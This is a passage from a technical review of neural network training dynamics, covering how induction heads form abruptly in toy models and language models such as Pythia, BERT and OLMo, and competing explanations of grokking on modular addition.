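To find out which of these changes the jump required, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that had only three parameters, which controlled attention to the previous token, matching, and general attention to labels. When he fixed the third at zero, the jump still occurred, so the network does not first have to learn to attend to labels in general. The remaining two-parameter model, together with the classifier, also reproduced how the training data affected whether the full network memorised labels or looked them up.

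Reddy then used only eight labels, each appearing once in the context, so picking a label from the context was no better than picking any label. Only two of six runs learned to look up the answer, while the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable under these conditions.

### Three nested steps and a cliff

To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss with three parameters. Call them p for the strength of previous-token attention, m for the strength of matching, and r for how well the classifier reads out a label that attention delivers to it. The first two combine into

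$$y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

which sets how strongly the target attends to the correct label. The loss is then

$$\ln\!\Big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\Big), \qquad z = r\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \quad z' = r\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

Here z is how far the correct label's score exceeds the scores of the other labels in the context, and z′ is how far it exceeds the scores of labels not in the context.

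With all three parameters at zero, both leads are zero and the loss is ln 32, or 3.47. In the guessing phase, only r grows, so z′ increases while z stays at zero, and the loss falls towards ln 8, or 2.08. The parameter m has no gradient until r is above zero, because y affects the loss only through r. Similarly, p has no gradient until m is above zero. The parameters therefore grow in the order r, m, p.

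This resembles the product of three factors described earlier, but the exponentials make the final drop steeper. When m is 5, raising p from 0 to 5 increases the target's attention to the correct label from about 10% to 88%. Reddy describes the loss as having a cliff. r grows slowly until the network reaches the edge, and then m and p grow quickly.

The formula also explains the failures with eight labels. At the start, the push on r is

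$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

which is zero when L equals N. The starting point is then a saddle point, and small differences decide whether the network reaches the good solution or the poor one.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues used a similar task but tested the parts of the circuit directly. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. The model had to give the label that had followed that image earlier. The labels were chosen at random for each sequence from a set of five, so chance accuracy was 20%.

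The loss of a two-layer transformer plateaued at ln 2, about 0.69, with 50% accuracy. The model had learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the context. Then the loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed. Although the model had trained on a fixed dataset, it now also succeeded on new characters and new pairs of labels.

The researchers then repeated the training while clamping parts of the circuit, which means overriding a chosen activation with its ideal value at every training step. This lets the rest of the model learn as if that part were already perfect. Copying the first layer's finished weights from another run was less reliable. The result depended heavily on which run the weights came from, because each run stores the same information in different directions of the hidden state.

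They clamped activations in a model with one active induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
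| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to cause the transition: the previous-token step, matching, and copying the label to the output. Matching and copying were each learned smoothly once the other parts were in place, as the product-of-factors account predicts. No run in this series left only the previous-token step to learn, so the evidence about that step is less direct.

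Giving the model the copying step shortened the transition at least as much as giving it the previous-token step, even though the previous-token clamp provided some extra help by keeping two kinds of information separate. Earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy.

The same method showed why some datasets delay the transition. Adding more classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, because the model had to tell more items apart. Adding more labels slowed only copying, since the model had more outputs to learn. Either change delayed the whole circuit.

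The clamping experiments also showed that a progress measure can reveal when a part of the circuit appears in a normal run, but not how fast the model would learn that part if the other parts were already in place. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run, made the matching step perfect in each, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying appeared suddenly. But when they made matching perfect throughout training, copying developed smoothly.

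The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. The strongest one alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the others without it. Any one of the eight could learn the task if it was the only active head from the start, but the transition came later, so the extra heads sped up learning.

### Single tokens before pairs

In both of these tasks, the context contains one correct label to copy, but in real text the same word can be followed by different words. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They drew a new table of probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the context.

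In the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 3 1 2 1, five of the nine tokens are 1, so a model that only counts single tokens predicts another 1. But 2 followed three of the four earlier 1s and 3 followed the other, so a model that counts pairs predicts 2. The best estimate also adds one to each count, because a short sequence may not contain every possible pair. With three possible tokens, the estimated probabilities are 4/7 for 2, 2/7 for 3 and 1/7 for 1.

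A two-layer transformer learned this task in stages. It first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted from single-token counts. The loss then stayed nearly flat for a long time before a second rapid drop, when the model began to use counts of token pairs. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it averages over these tokens instead of copying one. In one-layer models, the second drop never occurred. When the next token depended on the previous two, the two-layer model used pairs for a while before it used triples.

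*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training stalls at these simpler solutions. The gradient for each weight is the model's error multiplied by that weight's effect on the prediction, averaged over sequences. Suppose the correct probabilities depend on the last two tokens but the model uses only the last one. Its errors on individual sequences cancel out across all sequences with the same last token. If the weights' effects also depend only on the last token, the gradient is zero and no small change to a weight helps.

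They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer this becomes exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. They therefore call the simpler solutions near-stationary points. These points already contain a working partial solution, unlike the saddle point at zero in the toy models. However, the unused head and the layer that would read its output still depend on each other.

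In their experiment with triples, both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly. Both then shifted to the previous token, and the loss plateaued until one head moved on to the token two positions back. The heads in the experiments by Yüksel and colleagues similarly began by converging on the same pattern, the strongest one.

### Weak pushes off the plateau

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) worked out why a model trained on Markov chains with ten possible tokens reliably leaves a flat plateau in the right direction. The loss of their simplified transformer also plateaus while the model uses single-token counts, then drops abruptly when it starts using pair counts. Only two of its attention parameters matter for the drop, and they correspond to p and m in Reddy's earlier model.

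If one replaces sums over the sequence with their long-run averages, the first useful term in the loss is the product of p and m. The plateau is then a saddle point, where making both parameters negative lowers the loss as much as making both positive, although only the positive direction leads to an induction head. Real sequences are finite, however, and that adds two weak pushes in the right direction. Near the plateau, for a model that predicts only the last token of a sequence of length N,

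$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}$$

The push on p exists because a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the token it was at two steps earlier, so attending to the previous token helps a little even without matching. For ten tokens, F is about 0.08. The push on m exists because the current token is slightly more common than average in the contexts before tokens that often follow it. Matching can use this even while first-layer attention is still evenly spread. I is always positive, and H_N, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, grows like the logarithm of N.

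Matching therefore grows faster than previous-token attention. Once the parameters are large enough, the softmax in the attention layers creates a cliff in the loss, as in Reddy's earlier analysis. The predicted wait is proportional to N/ln N.

Gibson and colleagues tested the account by replacing the second-to-last token with a random draw, which removes the direct push on p. Matching still grew in proportion to time, but previous-token attention now grew with time squared, as expected if only the growth of matching drives it. The predicted wait also held in a standard two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings changed the scaling, so the formula doesn't give the timing for a typical language model.

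The slow start has a different cause in each analysis. In Reddy's label task, attention gets no training signal until the classifier has learned to read out labels. In the Markov task, the simplified model's output can already use whatever attention retrieves, so the start is slow because attention itself grows slowly.

### Does the early guessing phase help?

In all these experiments, the model first learns the best answer that does not need the circuit. Reddy's results suggest that this stage is useful, since most runs failed without it. Edelman and colleagues found the opposite. When they trained on Markov chains whose single-token counts were uninformative, the model learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when they tested it on the original kind of chain. They suggest that the simpler solution delays the better one. However, changing the chains in this way can also change how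 much there is to learn from pairs of tokens, which weakens the comparison.

In a simplified model by Edelman and colleagues, the output just adds up the tokens that attention selects, so the model can guess from single-token counts without training a classifier. The delay could instead come from the first training step, which pushes the first layer towards the current token. This suits single-token counting, but the circuit needs the previous token. The strong preference for the current token disappears on chains where single-token counts are uninformative.

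The guessing phase may therefore help when it trains a part that the finished circuit will use, and hinder when it moves attention to the wrong place. One of the clamping runs by Singh and colleagues fits this idea. When they supplied copying, the model ruled out all labels absent from the context from the start, so it didn't have to learn to guess, yet it still learned the rest quickly. With eight labels, Reddy's networks may have lacked a trained classifier, which guessing would normally have provided. Reddy notes that language models often share weights between input and output, which could make the slow phase unnecessary.

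*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that 19 numbers describe the whole training of a simplified two-layer transformer that starts from zero weights. Only three of these became large, one for each step of the circuit. Training those three alone produced an induction head slightly sooner than training all 19. But one of the three is the output weight, which first learns to return the average of everything in the context. This is a form of guessing, so the experiment does not settle the question and shows only that the circuit can form without training the other 16 numbers.

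### Which part is slowest?

Muşat and colleagues also derived when each part appears. With N item-label pairs in the context, the output weight emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Matching comes second and previous-token attention third, both after times proportional to N². Matching takes this long because the preceding item makes up only about 1/N of an untrained first layer's output, and an untrained second layer dilutes the signal by another factor of N. Once matching works, previous-token attention gets a strong signal and develops quickly, so most of the wait is for matching.

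In most of the other studies, the second attention layer starts to learn before the first, although Edelman and colleagues saw this clearly only in their simplified model. The findings differ more on how quickly the output is learned. Reddy found that learning to read out labels is the slow part and that attention follows quickly, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that the output is the fastest part.

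The tasks probably account for much of this difference. In the experiments by Muşat and colleagues, labels are vectors that the model can pass straight to the output, so one number is enough for copying. Reddy's classifier and the model by Singh and colleagues have to learn what to output for each label. The clamping results show that the answer can change even within one task, since more labels slow copying and more classes slow matching.

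The studies also differ on how much a longer context lengthens the wait. Doubling the context quadruples the wait in the theory by Muşat and colleagues, but less than doubles it in the theory by Gibson and colleagues. A likely reason is that each item in Muşat's task occurs only once before the query, so every added pair is a distraction. In Gibson's ten-token Markov chain, a longer sequence also contains more earlier copies of the current token, which give more examples of what comes next. In associative-recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the wait grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, which is closer to Muşat's result.

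## Sudden drops inside the smooth loss curves of language models

A language model's loss curve is mostly smooth, with a small bump when the model forms induction heads. The smooth parts can still hide sudden learning, because the loss averages over very different predictions, from closing a bracket to continuing a numbered list. If the model learns each of these suddenly but at a different time, the separate drops can disappear in the average.

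### How many drops add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills help far more often than others. The k-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens

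$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the shares shrink. Suppose the network learns the most common skills first, and every missing skill costs the same on the tokens that need it. After n skills, the loss that remains to be removed is then roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve that researchers find when they plot language-model loss against model size or amount of data.

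As a small example, suppose α = 1, so the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. Suppose also that a missing skill adds 1 nat of loss on each token that needs it, that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is needed, and that the network learns the first skill at step 100.

| Skill just learned | Step | Share of tokens that need it | Average loss before | Average loss after |
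|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 61% | 1.000 | 0.392 |
| 2nd | 400 | 15% | 0.392 | 0.240 |
| 3rd | 900 | 6.8% | 0.240 | 0.173 |
| 10th | 10,000 | 0.61% | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| 100th | 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.00611 | 0.00605 |

At step 10,000, the loss on tokens that depend on the tenth skill falls from 1 to 0 at once, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.006. In real language models, even the early drops would be small. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia. At that value, only about 8% of tokens would depend on the most common skill.

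They also showed that an actual network can behave this way. They trained a simple network on 500 versions of the sparse parity task, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100, and a marker in the input showed which version applied. Some versions were much more common than others. The loss on each version plateaued and then dropped, with the drops coming roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly.

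Those data were designed to consist of separate skills, which may not be true of ordinary text. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills at once. They also concede that learning might be gradual at every level, and say that their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Even the sharp falls are uncertain, because they had only one training run per size and a sharp fall on a single token could be noise.

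### When single skills appear in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues followed individual skills through training instead of comparing finished models. They used five sizes of Pythia, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten training runs of each size from different random starting weights. After the first thousand steps, the saved copies (checkpoints) are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. They tested four skills with one prompt each:

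- copying the last token of a string that appears twice
- completing a word that occurred earlier in the text
- giving the next number in a numbered list
- naming Mary, not John, as the person to whom John gives something.

Runs of the same model size acquired a skill at widely different times. Larger models acquired skills earlier on average, and every run with 160 or 410 million weights eventually learned to copy, while some runs of the smaller models never did. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Since probability can register small improvements, the jump is not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

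To find out what had changed, they compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the later one, without changing any weights, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the jump, and replacing fewer recovered less. For copying, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, as in an induction circuit.

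Unlike the similar transplant in the grid-filling model, this one worked, probably because the rest of the network had already learned almost everything it needed to use the new patterns. The earlier Pythia checkpoint comes at most 1,000 steps before the later one, so its other layers had had nearly as much training. The experiment therefore shows that attention was the last missing part, but not how long the other parts took to learn.

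Testing with single prompts limits how far these results generalize. Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because different prompts for the same task had different onset times, so a score averaged over many prompts could rise more gradually than the score on any one. Different copying prompts did rely on some of the same heads. In the models with 410 million weights, the sets of 16 heads overlapped on average almost five times as much as expected by chance, although in one run the overlap was barely above chance. The skills are also elementary, and all the models have fewer than a billion weights. In Pythia training, 1,000 steps cover about two billion tokens, so a jump between neighbouring checkpoints could still have taken hundreds of steps.

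### Grammar in BERT

In BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, one such change is large enough to see in the total loss. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT three times from different random starts. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

They linked this drop to syntactic attention structure, in which some heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as those between verbs and their objects or adjectives and their nouns. To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest attention fell on the grammatically linked word. This score jumped at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy then jumped on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two similar sentences, such as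 "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Both jumps remained when they replaced the accuracy scores with continuous measures.

The order of events suggests that the attention structure made the grammatical ability possible, but finished models gave no support for this. Among 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, those with more syntactic attention had neither lower loss nor better grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the results were as follows:

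| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never came. Accuracy still reached 67%, well above the 50% that guessing would give, so BERT can learn a good deal of grammar in other ways. But encouraging the structure produced the highest loss of all. Either too much syntactic attention is harmful, or any extra term that interferes with attention is harmful, in which case part of the damage from suppression may be unrelated to syntax. The timing is better evidence for a causal link, because when the researchers shifted when the structure appeared, the grammatical ability still came after it.

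Suppression also revealed a competing solution. The suppressed model's loss began to fall at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, as the model learned to use more distant words. A short period of suppression gave a small advantage, which had disappeared by step 300,000. After longer suppression, the syntactic structure no longer jumped suddenly, even after the penalty was removed. The worst time to remove the penalty was around step 6,000, while the competing solution was forming.

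The suppressed model also went through several changes that its smooth loss curve didn't show. Its total loss fell gradually after step 6,000, but when Chen and colleagues tested it on passages of fixed length, it improved in spurts, first on long passages and then on shorter and shorter ones. In normal training the improvements seemed to come all at once, though the checkpoints at that stage may have been too far apart to separate them.

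### Searching for drops without knowing the skill

These experiments started from skills that the researchers already had in mind. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that looks for hidden changes without a list of skills. It splits the loss in two ways, by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. For an example x, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

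$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where each b is one direction. Every term multiplies the slope of the loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most strongly at various points in training, and discards those along which the average loss did not fall. It then groups examples whose loss changes in a similar way along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

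Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on three-digit addition, a task whose component skills they already knew. In 147 + 285, for example, the last digits add up to 12, so the model has to carry a 1 to the next column. They trained a three-layer transformer with nine million weights and recorded the loss on each output digit every 20 steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the positions in the answer, because the model learned these at different times. It did not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% with POLCA.

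They also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the curve's largest change of pace came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. None of the groups based on ordinary loss had one, compared with 35.5% of the POLCA groups. Every curve has a point where its pace changes most, so this criterion detects late changes that are not necessarily sharp. A drop along one direction also may not be a sudden gain in ability, because movement in other directions can offset it. The ordinary loss was often smooth on the same examples where POLCA found a sudden change.

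In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with recognisable grammar. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. The researchers chose the final labels partly by hand. POLCA has so far worked only on small models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation to find the high-curvature directions.

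### Different circuits at different times

For larger models, researchers have to rely on the checkpoints developers release. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares three models that use about a billion weights per token. It tracks induction heads and attention sinks (heads that put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is).

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
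|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with at least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion (earliest available) |
| First checkpoint at which at least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| How the number of sinks grew | Gradually | From 7% to 70% of heads between two checkpoints | Gradually |

The two kinds of head form at very different times in training, so a sudden change in one is weak evidence about the other. The shapes of the curves are less certain. The two checkpoints around OLMo's jump are almost 150 billion tokens apart, so the rise between them could have been fairly slow. Each model also had only one training run. Baherwani and colleagues found that onset times in smaller models depend heavily on the random start, so the difference between OLMo's jump and OLMoE's gradual rise may not come from their architectures.

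Induction heads also kept changing after they first appeared. Of all the heads in either the earliest or the final set, only about a third were in both. In Pythia, some early induction heads later became attention sinks. Removing these heads soon after they formed cut accuracy on repeated random tokens by about 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads later attended to the earlier copy of the current token instead, and removing one of them at the end of training still reduced accuracy. The skill can thus persist while the heads responsible for it change.

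A much later change occurs in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted the model's retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints. These heads copy needed information from far back in the text. The model had to find a random five-character passphrase in a long passage, and a head counted if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the trials. The count stayed at about 100 until roughly two trillion tokens of training, then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449.

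Retrieval heads clearly matter in the finished model. Disabling 87 of them reduced its success rate from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. The evidence for a sudden rise in their number is weaker because it comes from a single run, and a count of heads above a threshold can jump when many of them improve slightly at about the same time. Bayram also found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau above 300 unless later training or different test settings changed the count.

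None of these checkpoint studies explains why a circuit forms when it does. A circuit may form when the right kind of text suddenly appears in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested this for induction heads by estimating how strongly each training sample affected them, then retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights on altered data. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless repeated strings. Deleting influential samples, up to 10% of the data, made the heads form later, and duplicating such samples made them form earlier. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

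Moving influential samples from earlier or later in training into the transition also sped up the development of induction heads. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the changes to the data. The researchers conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, and that repetitive text only speeds this up. This fits the simplified models of mutually dependent parts, whose sudden drops also don't require a change in the data.

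## Why generalisation comes late in grokking

Explaining grokking requires identifying what still changes the weights once the training loss is near zero, and why the change takes so long. Modular addition is the best-understood case because researchers have worked out how the trained network calculates its answers.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and used the whole training set at every step, so each step was one pass through the data (an epoch). They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and set the weight decay to 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 epochs.

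A network can memorise an answer for each training pair or find a rule that works for every pair. The rule these transformers learned treats numbers as angles. If a full circle has 113 equal steps, adding two numbers means adding two angles, and because each full turn returns to the starting point, the final position gives the sum modulo 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120 steps, which is one full turn plus 7 steps, so 120 modulo 113 is 7.

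The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The vectors for the inputs a and b contain cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these together, which gives the cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

They compute the sine of the sum in a similar way. The last step then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

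$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the α's are positive constants. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network in the main run used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would identify the right answer, but only by a small margin. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the number eight places away would score 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other number scores more than about 2.6.

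Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

### Three stages behind a flat test loss

Knowing the rule, they could measure how much of it was present at any point in training. They defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the scores. If it is low, the network has the rule, even if memorised answers still drown it out.
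- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so the removal hardly affects a network that memorises. If excluded loss is high, the network depends on the rule even for its training pairs.

These measures divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
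|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the rule, but neither the training loss nor the test loss shows this. Test loss stays high because the memorising part of the network still produces wrong scores for unseen pairs. It drops during cleanup, when the network removes that part. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and then more steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both stages.

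Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, so the boundary between the two later stages is less sharp than their names suggest. The measures also require the final frequencies, so nobody could have used them during training to forecast this run's drop.

### What moves the weights after memorisation

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, even at 100% accuracy. Let the margin m be the lead of the correct answer's score over the combined score of all the others. The loss on one example, and the size of the push on the correct answer's score, are

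$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The loss and the size of its gradient are both about 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Training can always lower the loss by widening the margin, but the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

Adam's rescaling can still turn a tiny gradient into a normal-sized step. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where this process ends. When a weight θ has settled, its gradient g satisfies

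$$\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon} + \lambda\theta = 0$$

where λ is the weight decay and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is the rescaled gradient, which stays close to full strength until g is about as small as ε. The margin therefore stops growing at about ln(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In their runs with a weight decay of 1, margins levelled off where the formula predicts. Without weight decay, they kept rising.

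After memorisation, wider margins still reduce the loss, and weight decay still shrinks the weights. If two solutions give the same margin, training favours the one that needs smaller weights.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built an explanation on this advantage in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In their account, grokking requires a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises, with the generalising circuit being more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is faster, and weight decay then gradually shifts weight norm to the more efficient circuit.

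They used a small simulation to test whether these ingredients are enough to delay generalisation. Two fixed lookup tables represented the two circuits, and training adjusted only the strength of each. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so it grew slowly when it started low, as in the toy models of mutually dependent weights. With all three ingredients, test loss fell late. It never fell when the generalising table was the less efficient one, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

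The rule becomes more efficient than memorising as the dataset grows, because each additional training pair requires more memorisation while the rule stays the same. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of weight per pair and that the rule needs 1,000 units in total. The rule then needs less weight than memorising once there are more than 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. To test how the weight needed changes with dataset size, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data to make them rely almost entirely on the rule. For scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not.

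The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, called ungrokking. If a network that has already learned the rule continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution and test accuracy should collapse. In experiments, test accuracy did fall from high to near zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the strength of weight decay did not affect where this happened, as the theory also predicted. This is strong evidence for the theory, because slow learning of the rule would not explain why a network later loses it.

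Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs showed this "semi-grokking", a late rise to an intermediate test accuracy, which was 83% in one run. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, and some of these runs might have generalised fully with more training.

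Experiments on weight decay mostly agree with this account. In the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained, weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Without weight decay, test loss never fell and excluded loss never rose, so the rule apparently did not form. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared network depths, architectures and activation functions on addition modulo 97. They found that weight decay mattered most and that grokking occurred only in a narrow range of strengths. Too much weight decay can stop a network from fitting even its training data.

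However, grokking can also happen without weight decay, as it did in the original division run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also bias training towards efficient circuits, though more weakly. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, which their simulation assumes.

### From lazy to rich learning

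Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that needs no weight decay. A network can sometimes fit its data while its weights **w** stay so close to their starting values **w**₀ that its output is almost a linear function of the change:

$$f(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x}) \approx f(\mathbf{w}_0,\mathbf{x}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{w}_0,\mathbf{x})\cdot(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_0)$$

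In lazy learning, a network only recombines the features it had at the start (the properties of the input that it responds to), whereas in rich learning the features themselves change. On one account, a network groks if it first fits the training data lazily, with features unsuited to the task, and later develops better ones.

The paper's main example is a simple network without attention that has to learn the square of a particular weighted sum of its inputs. If the network keeps its initial features, the number of examples it needs to generalise grows with the square of the number of inputs. If it can adapt its features, the number grows only in proportion to the inputs. With 100 inputs, these numbers are on the order of 10,000 and 100. Between these sizes, the network can fit the training data lazily, but it can generalise only by changing its features. In the experiment, it first fitted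 the data partly with a linear function, which made test loss rise. After one or two thousand epochs, its weights began to line up with the correct weighted sum, and test loss fell.

That network was trained with plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weight norm increased. The same was true of a similar network that learned addition modulo 23. Grokking therefore does not require the weight norm to fall.

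To control the delay, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the data before its features change. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. The same adjustment worked on the one-layer transformer from the modular-addition experiments. There, though, a smaller constant also means the network needs larger weights to produce the same scores, so weight decay counteracts memorisation more strongly. The transformer result fits both explanations, so the runs without weight decay are better evidence for lazy learning.

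The two explanations are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one, and treats weight decay as something that can trigger or accelerate the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that the weight norm's correlation with grokking is widely observed but its causal role is unclear. The lazy-to-rich theory does not predict how long the delay will be, and Kumar and colleagues say that the role of optimisers such as Adam remains poorly understood.

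### When the computer rounds the gradient to zero

Weight decay may sometimes seem necessary because computer arithmetic has limited precision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the margin m grows very large. Softmax adds e^(−m) to 1, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The loss and the gradient on the correct answer's score then become exactly zero. They call this Softmax Collapse.

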